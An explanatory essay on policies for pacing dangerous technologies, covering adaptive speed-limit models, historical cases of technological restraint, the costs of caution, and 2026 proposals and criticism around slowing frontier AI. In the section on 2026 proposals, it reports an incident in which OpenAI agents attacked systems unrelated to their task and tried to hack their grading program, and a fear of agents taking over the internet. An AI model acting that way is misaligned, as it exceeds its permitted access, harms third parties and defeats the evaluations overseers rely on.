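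A good safety policy can favour speed even when haste adds some danger, because some precautions cover many projects at once. A programme that tests sewage for new viruses costs the same whether one laboratory is doing risky work or ten are. But each laboratory needs its own protective equipment, and the model leaves out costs that rise with the number of laboratories.

The model also assumes that governments choose the best available policy, which the history of steamboats and asbestos gives little reason to expect. And it speeds up every technology evenly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of what can happen otherwise, in which protection improves only with the passing of time, t, and the danger at any moment is

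(1 + t)^k / (1 + t)^2,

where k is higher when dangerous technology advances faster. With k = 0.5, the danger over all future time adds up to 2, which leaves a survival chance of e^(−2), or about 14%. With k = 1.5 the sum is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. This resembles the pacing problem that Marchant described. If institutions improve at their own speed, slowing only the dangerous technology lets them catch up, but slowing the institutions and protective tools as well would gain nothing.

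### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that people know how large the risks are. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask how fast to expand a technology's use while people are still learning its risks. They distinguish learning by doing (using the technology on a larger scale and seeing what happens) from learning by waiting (holding the scale steady while evidence comes in). Using more asbestos sooner, for example, would not have revealed the cancers much earlier, because they took decades to appear.

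Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of bringing benefits worth 10 a year and a 20% chance of doing harm worth 20 a year, and nobody can withdraw it after its release. The best choice over ten years depends on how people can learn about the harm:

- Releasing it fully at once is worth 4 a year on average, or 40 in total.
- If a year's wait would reveal any harm, waiting and then releasing it only if it is safe is worth 72.
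- If only use reveals the harm, waiting teaches nothing. Releasing it at a tenth of full scale for a year, then expanding only if it is safe, is worth about 69.

A company that collected the benefits but bore none of the harm would expect to gain 80 by releasing fully right away, so it would not wait.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up the technology in each period. The regulator resets the cap as evidence comes in, each time choosing the level it would pick if it ran the technology itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no tax, fixed cap or other rule in their model gives society a better worst-case result, whatever the company privately knows and however willing it is to take risks.

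The company may go more slowly than the cap allows, and the regulator neither rewards nor punishes it for doing so. In the model, the company is always at least as willing to take risks as society is, so if it holds back, it has usually seen a reason for caution that society would share. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among the rules with the same guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. A government could therefore keep to it without binding itself in advance.

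These results depend on the strong assumptions that nobody can reverse the technology's spread, that there is only one company, and that the regulator can enforce a hard cap. If the company could evade the cap, or a rival abroad could ignore it, the guarantee would no longer hold. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the cap and how anyone would monitor or enforce it.

### Restraint against strong incentives

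Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology, though many still need investigation. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) reports that states started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, planned a weapon 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but it remained a plan. Restraint was sometimes accidental, as when English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

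Many of these technologies were unattractive. Teller's bomb was far larger than any military target required, and long-range missiles left little use for a nuclear-powered bomber. The Verfassungsblog essay attributes some cases to cost or doubts about feasibility and others to political infighting, but finds a few in which treaties, public pressure or fear of the risks seem to have mattered. It adds that people forget weapons nobody built, and that an abandoned project looks less promising in hindsight than it did at the time. Both points are fair, but we can't tell from this collection how often restraint succeeds, because it leaves out the dangerous technologies that people went on to build.

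AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for cases where the incentives were clearly strong. It investigated three:

- solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere
- nuclear power
- challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine

The estimates of what people gave up come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

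| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held people back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments needed first |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Bans, costly safety rules and local opposition |
| Challenge trials for Covid vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives | Ethics boards and medical norms |

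These are rough orders of magnitude. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives the main doubt about them as who could have collected the gains. A Covid vaccine two months earlier would have been worth a great deal to the public, but perhaps not much more to the company that sold it. If no company or government stood to gain much, these cases are weaker evidence that they can resist temptation.

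AI companies, by contrast, expect to earn a lot from their products. Verfassungsblog notes that restraint came more easily when a technology took a long time to develop, earned nothing during development and belonged to a single institution. AI has few of these features. It is also harder to police than nuclear power because a data centre that trains an AI model may look much like one that updates a search engine, as AI Impacts points out. If one powerful system could do worldwide harm, AI would need better controls than reactors have.

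### The costs of caution

The same cases show that restraint can do serious harm when the feared technology would have replaced something worse. Coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, so a country that delays building reactors may prolong a larger danger. AI Impacts reports that safety oversight made American nuclear plants about ten times more expensive to build. That estimate probably overstates the effect of regulation, since high interest rates and badly managed projects also raised costs.

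Caution can also prevent people from learning. Until about 1970, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut the cost of new plants by a roughly constant fraction. Then regulation and public opposition reduced the number of plants and small experiments, so engineers had fewer chances to make reactors cheaper and safer. Opponents of geoengineering similarly object to experiments because nobody has shown that the technique is safe, even though showing that would require experiments.

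Regulators have little reason to correct such mistakes. The public blames them if they approve something harmful but rarely if they block something useful. The first Covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual methods, although earlier trials might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month. A speed limit on AI could go wrong in the same way if the agency that set it were held accountable only for accidents.

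### Proposals to pace AI in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had improved much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was a recent incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that a more capable group could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

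Amodei thought that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider the pause that an open letter proposed that year premature. By 2026, Amodei argued, researchers had models worth studying, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
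2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. It also published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI systems, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

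In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government control the pace of the most advanced work. It would also make companies wait, for a suggested 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help build the next one. He still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

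The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

Limiting AI capability requires a way to measure it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text before its developers train it for particular tasks. The model's loss L is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to each word that actually came next, and its perplexity is e^L. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI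 Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks it could be a good choice as one of several measures. A limit based on perplexity also has an advantage over a cap on computing power, because companies keep finding ways to get more out of the same computers.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. He argued that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Companies could also game the measure, and capping it would push them to do more reinforcement learning.

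In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure this problem using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a combined index of AI tests rose 52% as fast as they did among the best downloadable models overall (95% range 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' private models behaved the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The real effect could be smaller, because companies under a cap would probably put more effort into the other stages of training.

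### What the critics say

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that his September proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was then preparing to sell shares to the public. The government would make competitors adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but banks accept supervisors because the law requires it. Evaluators who earn a fraction of what the company's employees beside them earn may hope for a job there. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. Amodei now proposes a legal requirement, which would answer part of this objection, but someone other than the companies would also have to choose and pay the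 evaluators.

Others think the voluntary steps are too small. Anthropic has promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this wait absurdly short. Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models lead to a dangerous one. Six waits of 14 days would then add at most 84 days, and less if researchers kept working with older models during them. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 12 to 18 months, about the lower end of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

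Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced these measures, which suggests that investors did not expect them to cost much.

The hardest disagreement is about China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so American companies that slowed down alone would lose their lead before finishing the safety work. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as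 it could without falling behind. Amodei opposes a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

Lifland's plan would need a way to check that both countries were keeping to the slowdown, and the confidential inspection tools built so far are only prototypes. Amodei's plan avoids this difficulty at first, but it can gain only as much time as the American lead allows. A slowdown within the United States might work if a year or two of extra research would be enough, as he hopes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing the point, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

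### What is binding and what is voluntary

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic | Voluntary, and under way |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Voluntary, as an experiment |
| Anthropic's delay in training its next model | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's publication of loss figures | Voluntary |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Urges the whole industry to take steps such as admitting evaluators |
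| Compulsory testing, and waits of 60 to 90 days | Amodei's proposal for a law |
| Limits on how far AI may exceed human ability | OpenAI's proposal to other companies |

Anthropic can drop its 14-day wait at any time, so the wait lacks the enforcement that Koh and Sanguanmoo's result requires. Some related rules bind companies. California's SB 53 makes large AI developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, but it does not limit how fast they improve their models. American export controls on advanced chips also bind companies, but they are meant to slow China. Any new federal law would have to pass Congress, where Democrats take control of both houses in January, as Parekh notes.
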